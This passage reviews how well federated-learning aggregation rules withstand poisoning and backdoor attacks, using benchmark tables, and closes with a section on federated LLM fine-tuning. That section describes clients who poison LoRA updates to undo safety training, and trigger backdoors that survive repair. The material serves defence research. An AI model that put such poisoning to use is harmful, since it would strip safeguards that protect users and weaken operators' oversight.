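| Plain mean | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Norm clipping | 65.8% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Krum | 65.8% | 43.9% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 67.1% | 46.0% | 73.6% | 71.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| SignGuard | 71.8% | 44.5% | 73.4% | 72.8% |
| FLAME | 74.6% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| DnC | 75.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| FLTrust | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

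With FedSGD on non-IID data, the filters that use no server data were little or no better than the plain mean. Krum, Multi-Krum and SignGuard were less accurate than the mean, and FLAME and DnC were about one percentage point more accurate. Norm clipping, which removes no gradients, did much better, with 63.5% accuracy. Attacks don't explain all of the fall in accuracy, because the defences' average accuracy without an attack also fell, from 74.7% to 63.0%.

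With FedOpt, most of the filters lost only one or two points on non-IID data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to clients taking several training steps per update, which makes the updates' statistics more stable. FedSGD experiments therefore overstate how much non-IID data hurts a filter in a system that uses FedAvg, at least at this moderate level of skew.

Defences are less effective against backdoors and other targeted attacks. With FedOpt on MNIST, the average success rate of attacks against FLAME rose from 6.3% on IID data to 40.3% on non-IID data, and against Krum it rose from 20.0% to 45.8%. Against FLTrust it fell from 21.0% to 13.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that most data-poisoning attacks are stronger when clients train locally for longer, because the attackers then have more steps to train the model to give wrong answers.

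### The price when nobody attacks

A server usually does not know whether it is under attack, so it matters how a defence affects accuracy in ordinary rounds. The *SoK* benchmark gives accuracy without an attack only as an average over defences, but two papers that propose attacks list it for each defence. Their authors had no stake in any particular defence. In the table, tasks A and B come from *XFED* (2026), and tasks C and D from *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024). Each entry is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the defence replaces the plain mean and nobody attacks.

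| Rule | Task A (plain mean 74.8%) | Task B (95.0%) | Task C (97.9%) | Task D (85.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Trimmed mean | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | −2.7 | −0.4 | −2.6 | −5.7 |
| SignGuard | −0.4 | +0.3 | not tested | not tested |
| FLAME | not tested | not tested | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| FLTrust | −0.9 | +0.5 | −1.3 | −1.8 |

Multi-Krum, SignGuard and FLAME reduce accuracy by at most one point here. The median reduces it more because it discards the information in all but the middle value of each coordinate. These conditions are mild, though, and the median lost far more accuracy on Karimireddy and colleagues' very uneven split of MNIST.

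*LiBRA* (2026) tests Krum, which takes more computation than the other filters, against a backdoor triggered by a single pixel. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network.

| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 82.0% | 98.4% |
| Krum | 71.4% | 10.6% |
| Bulyan | 71.9% | 52.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.4% | 10.4% |
| Multi-Krum-Lite | 81.1% | 10.3% |

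Krum stopped the backdoor but lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 11 points. Multi-Krum also stopped it and lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Multi-Krum-Lite, the variant that *LiBRA* proposes, lost only about one point. It selects clients by "logit fingerprints" (logits are the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities). On Fashion-MNIST, an easier dataset, Krum lost 2.3 points and Multi-Krum less than one, so testing only on simple images would have missed most of the accuracy loss.

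Krum can weaken the model even when it never selects a poisoned update, because it passes on only one client's update. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) compares seven aggregation rules for training a model to detect anomalies in water infrastructure, where malicious clients train on fabricated or replayed sensor readings. Krum never selected a poisoned update, but the model's recall (the share of real anomalies it catches) fell by 9.2 points under each of the four data attacks.

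The same experiment also showed the opposite failure. Four of the seven rules accepted 73% to 100% of the updates trained on poisoned readings, and FoolsGold accepted every update from an attack that optimised its false readings. The updates looked normal because the clients had followed the training procedure correctly. The proposed remedy is to check each client's data before it takes part. This is possible for water systems because their readings must obey physical laws, but few other applications have such a test.

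### Easy datasets and weak attacks

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences from leading venues and counted how their authors had tested them.

| Choice of test | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| MNIST as the only dataset | about 30% |
| IID data | about 50% |
| FedSGD instead of FedAvg | about 40% |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | about 40% |
| Cross-device setting | 24% |
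| Accuracy reported for individual clients | 4% |

Khan and colleagues tested how much the dataset matters by training with the trimmed mean while 20% of clients carried out the attack that Fang, Cao and colleagues designed against it. With FedAvg, accuracy on MNIST fell by less than 1% (elsewhere the paper gives a fall from 98% to 96%). On CIFAR-10, it fell by up to 50%. Testing only on MNIST would have suggested that the trimmed mean solves the problem.

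On MNIST, averaging client updates with no defence can be about as accurate as using a defence. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports more than 98% accuracy for the plain mean, FoolsGold and the geometric median when 20% to 30% of clients are malicious. With 40% malicious, the plain mean reached 92.9%, compared with about 94% for FoolsGold and about 88% for the geometric median. The experiments leave out Krum because a single wrong selection can bring its accuracy close to zero.

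Results also depend on how researchers divide a dataset among clients. Fang, Cao and colleagues' method sorts clients into groups and gives each group a larger share of one class. Clients within a group have nearly identical data, and all clients have about the same number of examples. A Dirichlet split gives clients different numbers of examples and different sets of classes, and Khan and colleagues show that it resembles real federated datasets more closely. On Fashion-MNIST at the most unequal settings, the trimmed mean had 75% accuracy under attack with the group method but 59% with the Dirichlet split. Without an attack, the accuracies were similar, at 84% and 86%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack, which adapts its shift to the data in every round, lowered accuracy with the Dirichlet split from 59% to 51%.

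FedSGD makes defences look weaker because it learns slowly, which gives the attacker more rounds to do damage. In an earlier paper's test, one attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. With FedAvg, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds without the attack and 96% with it. The other faults in the survey, which are the use of MNIST, IID data and simple attacks, make defences look stronger.

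Overall accuracy can also hide harm. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and trained a model with trimmed-mean aggregation.

| Measure | Balanced data, no attack | Balanced data, attack | Unbalanced data, no attack | Unbalanced data, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 70.8% | 42.7% | 68% | 48% |
| Average of the ten class accuracies | 70.8% | 42.7% | 52% | 27% |

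When accuracy is averaged over classes, the model withstands the attack less well on unbalanced data than on balanced data. Overall accuracy makes the model seem to do better on unbalanced data, because it stays much more accurate on the one large class than on the nine small ones. In another test, on FEMNIST, the attack lowered overall accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients ended up below 66%.

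A filter's errors also affect the server's later steps. Khan and colleagues used FedRecover to rebuild the FEMNIST model after the attack, simulating a detector that missed 30% of the malicious clients and wrongly removed 30% of the honest ones. The rebuilt model reached 67% accuracy, barely above the damaged model's 66%. It reached 70% with a longer warm-up phase, in which clients send exact updates instead of letting the server estimate them. Such detection error rates are plausible, since FLDetector removed many honest clients when Khan and colleagues attacked it directly.

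### Large populations and small federations

Researchers commonly assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which in a federation of hundreds of thousands of phones would require an attacker to control tens of thousands. Khan and colleagues tested lower shares with a public dataset from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its 342,477 users served as clients in a language-modelling task, and the server sampled 50 of them per round for 1,500 rounds.

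The attack seriously damaged the plain mean when 20% of users were malicious, but did no damage when the malicious share was low. The paper gives the threshold as 5% in one place and 2% in another, so the safer reading is that the plain mean was unharmed below 2%, or about 6,800 malicious users. At 2%, a round of 50 clients has one malicious client on average, more than a third of rounds have none, and only about 0.3% have five or more.

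The threshold depends on the task. Khan and colleagues contrast their result with earlier tests on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of shopping records, in which attacks on the plain mean had some effect even when only 0.01% of clients were malicious. Those tests still led to the conclusion that federated learning is highly robust in practice as long as the server uses simple, low-overhead defences such as limiting the length of updates. Zhang and colleagues object that this work covered only small numbers of malicious clients and leaves open what larger groups could do.

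The Stack Overflow test covered only one untargeted attack. A low share of malicious clients gives less protection against a single enormous update, which needs only one round to do damage, or against the rare-input backdoors that Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues planted with 1% of users or fewer.

The argument from scale doesn't apply to small federations, where two compromised hospitals out of ten already make up 20% of the clients, the share that looks unrealistic for phones. Khan and colleagues accept that training among a few organisations is common and that small-scale tests matter for it, but they object that 76% of the papers tested nothing larger. Attacks may be less likely among organisations because they are easier to identify and hold to account than anonymous phones, but experiments on aggregation rules can't measure that.

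For federated learning on phones, a useful experiment samples clients, keeps the malicious share at a few percent or less and checks for backdoors. For hospitals, it uses few clients, data that differ widely between them and malicious shares of 10% or more. The *SoK* benchmark is much closer to the hospital setting because it has 20 to 50 clients, who all take part in every round.

### The plain mean in comparisons from 2026

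Several comparisons from 2026 confirm that the ranking of aggregation rules changes with the attack. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) tests the plain mean, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan, DnC and a new method, CRAFT, in 18 combinations of dataset and attack. The plain mean collapsed under several attacks but was competitive under small shifts, as it had been in Baruch and colleagues' tests. Bulyan was strong against one attack on two datasets but much weaker against attacks whose updates stay close to honest ones. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations and was within 1.7 points of the best rule in the other 11. This consistency is its main advantage, but the evidence comes from the paper that introduced it.

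*PoCQ* (2026) reaches a similar result for the mean with 20 participants, four of them malicious. On non-IID data, undefended averaging had the highest accuracy of all seven methods under both small shifts and the attack by Fang, Cao and colleagues. According to the paper, four attackers who stay within the honest range do less harm than a filter that occasionally rejects an honest update. Krum averaged only 46.0% accuracy on non-IID data but recovered on IID data. The trimmed mean and the median kept up with the undefended model against the subtler attacks but lost about nine points when malicious clients reversed their updates.

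In a banking and healthcare setting, *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from a robust rule. With 25% of clients malicious, the plain mean reached 65% to 68% accuracy and the trimmed mean 76.7%, compared with 84% without an attack. The trimmed mean recovered a little over half of the loss. When the system also added random noise to protect clients' privacy, accuracy fell back to about 65%, erasing the gain, because the noise scrambles the order of values on which the trimmed mean depends.

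Makris, Dousis and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies*, compared the plain mean with the median and several rules that change how the server or the clients optimise, such as server momentum. They used ten honest clients, 25 rounds and three image datasets. Every rule lost accuracy on non-IID data, and none was best throughout. The plain mean is not the only rule without a filter, and part of a new defence's gain over it could come from better optimisation.

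Defence is harder in decentralised federated learning, where there is no server and each participant exchanges models directly with a few neighbours and combines what it receives. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark of backdoors in this setting, finds that both defences designed for decentralised learning and those adapted from ordinary federated learning fail when as few as 15% of participants are malicious, especially on non-IID data. One possible explanation is that each participant has few neighbours. If 15% of participants are malicious and each participant has four randomly chosen neighbours, about 11% of participants have at least two malicious neighbours, so at least half the models they receive come from attackers. The benchmark also finds that robustness varies greatly with how participants are connected.

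### Fine-tuning language models

Khan and colleagues found that the papers in their survey relied on image classification. Clients can also fine-tune a large language model together, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small added matrices. Each client sends only those matrices, so its updates are much shorter than those of a full model. An attacker may aim to undo the model's safety training, and doing so barely affects the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

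*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack in which malicious clients replace their training data with examples of unsafe behaviour, which they can generate automatically, and otherwise follow the protocol. In the paper's experiments, the server had difficulty telling their models from honest ones. The proposed defence keeps all clients and, after training, fine-tunes the shared model on examples of safe behaviour that the server generates with a language model. This preserves the contributions of honest clients with unusual data, but it repairs only damage that the server's operator can anticipate. A backdoor with a secret trigger would probably survive, because the operator would not know which inputs to include.

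*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) also finds that traditional statistical defences fail on LoRA updates, but that malicious and honest updates still form separable patterns. The server therefore trains a classifier in advance, using features of LoRA updates labelled harmless or malicious, according to *FedLNS* (2026). The two findings are compatible because a classifier that has seen examples of both kinds may detect differences too subtle to find by comparing clients. Filtering updates this way made training more robust across several language models and shares of malicious clients, without reducing the model's usefulness.

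The classifier needs labelled examples of attacks in advance, and it does not carry over well between language models. Even with identical training data, a different architecture or starting checkpoint produces different update patterns, so each new model needs a new classifier. The patterns also drift during training, which can make a fixed classifier less reliable in later rounds. *FedLNS* also mentions Dim-Krum, which applies Krum only to the coordinates that change most under backdoors. Dim-Krum doesn't need labelled attacks, but it still requires most clients to be honest.
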